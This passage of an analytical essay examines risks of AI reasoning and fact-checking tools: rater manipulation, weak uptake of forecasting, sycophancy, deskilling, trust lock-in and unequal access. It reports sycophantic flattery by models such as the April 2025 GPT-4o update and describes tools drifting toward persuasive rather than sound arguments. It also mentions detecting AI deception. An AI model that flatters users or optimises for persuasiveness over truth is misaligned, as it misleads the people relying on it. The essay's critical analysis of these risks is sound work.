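Coordinated raters can also exploit the system. Bridging makes this harder because a campaign needs apparent support from opposing sides, but Selvam and colleagues found that a group of accounts could sometimes create a false appearance of agreement. X now also calculates a note's score using only ratings that it asked contributors to give, and holds the note back if this score differs too much from the overall one. Blocking a true note may be easier, since a campaign only has to remove one side's support. In simulations from *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025),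 coordinated raters completely suppressed the helpful notes they targeted and left other notes largely unaffected. Simulations can't show how well X would detect a real campaign, but AI makes it cheaper to run many accounts that behave like different people.

### When discoveries arrive faster than agreement

Human raters limit how far Community Notes can grow. R Street calculated that each displayed AI note took about 304 ratings and each displayed human note 908, counting ratings spent on notes that never appeared. Over seven months, about 33.6 million ratings produced roughly 41,000 displayed notes. If every displayed note had needed only 304 ratings, the same number of ratings would have produced about 110,000 notes, or 2.7 times as many. That would not be enough if ten times as many claims needed checking. The median wait for a verdict was about six hours for both AI and human notes,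 so AI writers have not made raters any faster.

More raters would not solve the whole problem, because opinions take time to form. People who rate a note about vaccines can draw on years of published research and public argument. In an intelligence explosion, they might have to rate a note about a week-old result in a field that is a year old. Many would not rate it or would follow their political side. A model trained on past ratings could not reliably predict what they would think after a proper discussion.

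Routine errors and new discoveries therefore need different treatment. AI could immediately correct misquotations, misreported statistics and old photographs presented as recent, with people checking only a random sample of the corrections. If about 5 per cent of the corrections were wrong, checking 1,000 would usually measure the error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, even if there were millions of corrections. But a random sample would contain few of the rare and important claims, so experts would have to review those separately.

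For a new discovery, a card could summarize the state of the evidence without giving a verdict. The summary might include the fact that two of three independent laboratories have reproduced a result, the reason the third could not, and the date of the next test. Raters with different politics could judge whether this summary was fair long before they agreed about the discovery. An official with two days to respond to a warning could use the summary immediately, whereas a system that displayed only settled conclusions might show her nothing in that time.

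## Whether people will use these tools and trust the right ones

In the 2010s, American intelligence analysts had access to forecasts that were often more accurate than their own reports but hardly used them. Officials could ignore AI advice in the same way. They could also come to rely on an untrustworthy AI tool, which may be worse.

### Why human forecasting stayed marginal

Between 2008 and 2018, research agencies in the American defence and intelligence services launched a dozen forecasting projects, according to the national-security website Lawfare. One was a prediction market on the intelligence agencies' classified network, where about 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) report in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* that these forecasts were more accurate than the predictions in traditional intelligence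 reports. The comparison is shaky because someone had to guess what probabilities the reports' wording implied. Even so, finished reports cited the market surprisingly rarely, only 10 to 20 times in its whole existence by one insider's estimate. No agency wanted to run it permanently, and its funding ran out in 2020.

Samotin and colleagues asked 25 national security professionals who knew these projects how to make such efforts last. Sixty per cent pointed to bureaucratic politics. For example, an analyst whose career depends on knowing a region has little reason to promote a method that might outperform her. Fifty-six per cent said decision-makers weren't interested in probabilities, and 48 per cent said people didn't know how accurate the forecasts were. Just 8 per cent blamed difficulty of use or a lack of transparency.

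*Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments* argues that forecasters find these explanations too convenient, since they blame everyone else. Its author often hears from leaders who are keen to try such methods, so ignorance and stubbornness can't be the full explanation. Perhaps the forecasts were accurate but too narrow to help with the decisions leaders faced.

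Finnveden guesses that forecasting methods help only modestly and that professions change slowly, which fits both accounts. In his Forethought article, he expects AI to do better because its many other advantages over human experts will eventually give people strong reasons to switch. AI can also turn a probability into a briefing about the decision people face, and they can get this help from an assistant they already use, without waiting for an agency to set up a forecasting programme. But AI does nothing to reassure experts who fear for their status. *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* adds that people who overrate their own judgement will probably dismiss AI advice too.

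Finnveden would like AI forecasters to start working with important institutions as soon as the forecasters work well, or even sooner. But he suspects that governments are slow to work with, and would improve the tools elsewhere first.

### What officials could use in 2026

For routine work, American officials' access to AI has improved a lot since early 2025, when MacAskill and Moorhouse complained about it. Before federal agencies can use a cloud service, it normally has to pass a security review called FedRAMP. According to an unofficial table in *FedRAMP AI authorization acceleration* (2026), high-security approval took 11 months for a Claude model released in June 2024 and about five months for one released in February 2025. In *AI in action* (2025), GSA, the agency that handles much of the government's purchasing, announced plans to drop the rule that an agency must sponsor an AI service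 before the review can start.

Kelley reports in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026) that by August 2026 agencies could use GPT-5.6, then OpenAI's latest models, through a version of ChatGPT that had passed the review. GSA also negotiated a half-price deal on ChatGPT for agencies, lasting 27 months from October 2026.

AI tools are harder to use for confidential work. A 2024 House of Representatives policy bars staff from entering sensitive information into chatbots, according to TechRadar's *‘Anthropic’s Claude models are no longer available’*. A congressional aide who received the company head's memo could ask a chatbot about his public claims but couldn't paste in the confidential parts. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to cover its classified networks, GovWin's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors*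 reports, but outsiders can't easily learn how officials use such systems. The public lists of federal AI uses leave out the Department of Defense and most national-security work, as FedScoop's *OPM drops Claude, adds Grok and Codex to AI use disclosure* explains.

A political dispute can also suddenly cut off access to a tool. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the government use Claude for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered agencies to stop using it. The State Department switched its internal chatbot to OpenAI's older GPT-4.1, and TechRadar reports that the chatbot then had information only up to May 2024, which made it 22 months out of date. If a century of progress took a decade, a tool that out of date would be missing about 18 years' worth.

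A court blocked the ban in March, but the dispute continued. In June, parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026). An office that builds its crisis procedures around one company's model therefore needs a backup ready from another company.

### Whether users reward honest models

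*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that people choosing between AI models in an open market will prefer honest ones. An episode in April 2025 suggests that this preference is limited. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, and the new version extravagantly praised users' ideas, including bad ones. OpenAI withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened another signal that limited flattery. Before the release, users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt that something was slightly off.

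The market corrected this mistake when users complained and the company responded. However, the flattery was crude enough that people joked about it, and ratings from ordinary users had helped cause it. A model that agreed with people only a little too often might have kept its good ratings and stayed in use.

Experiments support this worry. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reported that 11 leading models approved of users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did. In the paper's two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, flattering answers made people surer that they were in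 the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet participants rated those answers as better, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again.

Competition seems likely to favour honest models where mistakes soon hurt the user. An investor who buys flattering forecasts, for example, loses money and cancels the subscription. Competition seems much less likely to favour honesty on questions about politics or ethics, or in personal matters such as a quarrel, where users may never discover that the advice was bad. Many of the grand challenges involve questions like these. A minister who asks whether his own policy will work is especially badly placed, because he wants to hear yes and may have left office before anyone can tell.

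### Losing skills and distrusting everything

Even an honest tool can leave its users worse at thinking for themselves. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave AI help to some of nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice than students without one, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers removed most of the harm.

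Experienced professionals may also lose skills. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied Polish clinics that had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When doctors worked without the AI, they found growths in 22 per cent of patients, down from 28 per cent before the clinics introduced it. The study was not randomised, so another change, such as in the doctors' workload, may explain the drop.

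Neither study is about political judgement. Losing a skill matters mostly when the tool is unavailable, and the events of 2026 show that this can happen. A department that had let AI do its analysis for two years and then lost access during a crisis would be worse off than one that had never used AI. Regular exercises without AI would be an easy precaution and would also show how much skill staff had lost.

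Warning people to be careful with AI can also make them trust accurate information less. *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even If True or Human-Made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested the "AI-generated" label on almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. The label made people think headlines were less accurate, whether they were true or false. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false, so AI labels alone are unlikely to destroy trust. But if an AI system warned of a real danger, people would be slightly less inclined to believe it because they knew it was an AI. Telling users which subjects a tool does badly on should help more than a general warning, because it gives them a reason to doubt only some of its answers.

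### When nobody can tell that a tool is wrong

Forethought considers epistemic misalignment and trust lock-in the two biggest risks of rapid progress in AI reasoning tools. Epistemic misalignment is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable when it becomes a target.

Suppose a parliament has to vote in six weeks on legal rights for a new kind of AI system, and asks an AI research tool whether such systems are conscious. The tool's developer trained it on philosophers' ratings of thousands of arguments. The philosophers don't know the right answer, so their ratings depend partly on whether an argument is sound and partly on whether it is satisfying to read. Suppose these two qualities are unrelated, and arguments vary three times as much in how satisfying they are as in how sound they are. If an argument scores 10 points above average, typically 9 of those points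 will come from how satisfying it is and 1 from how sound it is, because each quality's share is proportional to the square of how much it varies. With more training, the ratings of the tool's arguments would rise steadily while their soundness hardly improved. If the most satisfying arguments also tended to be clearly less sound, more training would make the tool's arguments less sound.

The parliament might then deny protection to beings that can suffer, or give votes and property to machines that feel nothing. Unlike the danger of an adviser that deliberately misleads people, this doesn't require any human or machine to intend deception. Later events might also never reveal the mistake.

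Using AI systems to judge the arguments does not remove the problem, because their errors could grow from one generation of judges to the next. Over ten generations, a bias that shrank by 20 per cent per generation would fall to about a tenth of its size (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11), while one that grew by 20 per cent would become about six times as large (1.2^10 ≈ 6.2). Nobody knows which would happen on philosophical questions. Researchers could get some idea by testing the method on problems whose answers are known but hidden from the first judges.

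### When a poor tool keeps its users

Trust lock-in can begin with a decent product that comes first. Suppose a social network adopts an AI fact-checker that is right about 80 per cent of disputed claims, and two years later a rival offers one that is right about 95 per cent. The network tests the new tool against its archive of past verdicts, which the first tool produced. If each claim is either true or false and the two tools make mistakes independently, they will agree on 77 per cent of claims (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05). The better tool would seem to be wrong 23 per cent of the time, while a copy of the first tool would get a perfect score.

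Commercial incentives would make this worse, because a company can train its tool to criticise its competitors. Forethought also worries about tools presented as neutral but designed to promote an agenda. It thinks the mediocre early product is probably more likely.

The State Department's change of model suggests that large customers can leave a supplier quickly when they have to. This is only mildly reassuring, because the department switched under a presidential order unrelated to the accuracy of Claude's answers, and its staff kept using the same chatbot with a different model. Millions of separate users, each with habits and stored conversations, would find it harder to move together.

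The two risks affect some tools much more than others:

| Tool | How users discover mistakes | How a better rival can prove itself |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of the next few months | Events settle the question | By getting better scores in public |
| Forecasts decades ahead | Usually too late to help | Only indirectly, through its record on shorter questions |
| Misinformation tracking | Primary sources settle some claims, but others stay disputed | With difficulty, if people already treat the first tool's verdicts as the truth |
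| Conceptual research, such as work on consciousness | Often they can't | By being more convincing, which a worse tool might do better |

Forethought worries most about trust lock-in for misinformation tracking and about epistemic misalignment for conceptual research. Short-term forecasting is the safest of the three, but it could still do indirect harm if a good record of predicting elections a month ahead led people to trust the same system about the next thirty years, or about ethics. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that trust will carry over from checkable questions to uncheckable ones. That would be useful if the systems are also good at answering the uncheckable questions, but people may trust them on questions where they aren't.

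### Who gets the best advice

An honest and accurate tool can still do harm if only a few people have it. Forethought describes a loop in which whoever has the best reasoning tools uses them to gain money or political influence, then uses those gains to stay ahead. An opposition party with a good AI adviser might still keep losing arguments about the budget to a government with a much better one.

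In 2026, access to the strongest models became unequal mainly because of fears about hacking. Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to some technology companies, financial firms and others (The Straits Times, *US government works to give agencies use of Anthropic’s powerful Mythos*). In June the government imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). Anthropic restored access after weeks of negotiation. Later in June, OpenAI restricted the release of a new model at the Trump administration's request (AsiaOne, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

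Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, citing CNBC, describes plans that could give the White House a more regular say in who can use new models early, by letting it approve the companies that receive them. A White House official denied that the government approves or rejects releases and said that cooperation was voluntary. Outsiders would struggle to check this because many details of the process for vetting models remain confidential (Tucker, 2026, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*).

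These restrictions may well be justified, since a model that finds flaws in banking software could do great damage if misused. But the same model may give the best available advice on strategy and law, and a president who controls access could keep it from rivals without giving a political reason. Developers can separate the two uses to some extent. Federal officials planned to give agencies a modified version of Mythos, and developers could similarly offer courts, legislators and newspapers a version that reasons just as well but refuses to help with hacking. If that proves impossible, the law could at least require that opposition leaders and senior judges get access on the same day as the president's staff.

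### What audits and rival verifiers can do

Forethought wants reasoning tools to be open and auditable, so that people who disagree about a tool can look at how it works and how it has behaved. Few people in the intelligence interviews thought a lack of transparency was the obstacle, so openness probably won't attract many users. It is still useful because it lets outsiders check a tool's accuracy. A journalist or rival developer who inspects the fact-checker's records could find that it is right only 80 per cent of the time and tell everybody else.

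An audit also goes out of date when the developer changes the model. The update that made GPT-4o sycophantic would have made an audit from the week before useless, so evaluators need to repeat their main tests after every important update. OpenAI admitted that its pre-release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. An outside evaluator would have had a fair chance of catching the problem with a simple test, such as asking the model for opinions on good and bad business plans from equally hopeful users. Finnveden would add lie-detection tests, which look for signs that an AI is saying something it internally represents as false. These could expose deception, but not an honest mistake that the AI and its evaluators share. Evaluation therefore works better against sycophancy and bias than against epistemic misalignment.

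AI evaluators who depend on developers for money or access to models would have a reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest because bond issuers pay them for their ratings, and before 2008 they gave top ratings to many mortgage investments that later failed. Forethought would prefer the tools themselves to come from organisations whose incentives match the public's, because a developer makes thousands of small decisions that auditors will not examine one by one. It concedes that few such organisations have enough money. Charities and governments have interests too, and a government-funded fact-checker would have a conflict of interest when checking the government's claims.

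Having several rival verifiers would make people less dependent on any one of them. Suppose three verifiers are each wrong about 10 per cent of the claims they check. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. If all three share half of their mistakes, the figure is about 5.8 per cent, and if they share all of them, it is 10 per cent. Three verifiers that use the same underlying model may therefore be little better than one. It would also help if the verifiers had different politics. A conservative and a socialist might each believe a verifier from their own side, and would have good reason to listen if both verifiers approved the same tool.

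Verifiers also need protection from the people they may embarrass. After Anthropic refused some military uses of its model, the Pentagon named the company a supply-chain threat, under a power normally reserved for foreign adversaries. A small evaluator that criticised an AI system the government favoured would be much easier to punish. It would need funding that the government can't cut off and a legal right to test the system.

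### Whether to spread the tools early

One Forethought article lists among the harms of AI that early but imperfect systems may become hard to replace because people trust them. But another recommends getting early versions of tools into use where adoption is the main obstacle, even if they aren't very good yet, because people would get used to them and developers would learn from the results.

Forethought responds to the worry about lock-in by arguing that some tool will come first in any case. This reply works if a careful tool and a careless one would otherwise appear at about the same time, but it is weaker if the campaign for early adoption makes people choose sooner than they would have. For example, if a campaign persuades people to settle on a fact-checker in month 12 instead of month 24, and the tools' capability doubles every four months, they will choose one that is an eighth as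 capable as the one they could have had by waiting.

However, most AI products improve after people adopt them, because developers update them with newer models, so a tool's early weakness would be temporary. Its owner, its terms for holding users' data, and outsiders' ability to inspect it would be more likely to last. A careful group could therefore release a mediocre tool early without doing much harm, as long as it got these things right at the start. It would be worse for people to get used to an excellent tool from a secretive owner.

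The best policy also differs between tools. Short-term forecasting tools can spread now, because users will be able to tell which ones are bad. Misinformation trackers should spread only if their records are open and users can easily leave. Forethought worries that people will adopt tools for conceptual research too readily, before anyone can tell whether they help, so it makes sense to hold back from using them for decisions that are hard to reverse.

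Customers can protect themselves from lock-in fairly cheaply. The social network in the example could pay experts to check 500 claims a year without seeing any tool's verdict. That would measure each tool's accuracy to within about four percentage points, easily enough to show that the newcomer was better. Under GSA's agreement with OpenAI, agencies pay for what they use. That should make it easier to run a second model alongside ChatGPT than a fixed subscription would, although the discount gives agencies a reason not to.
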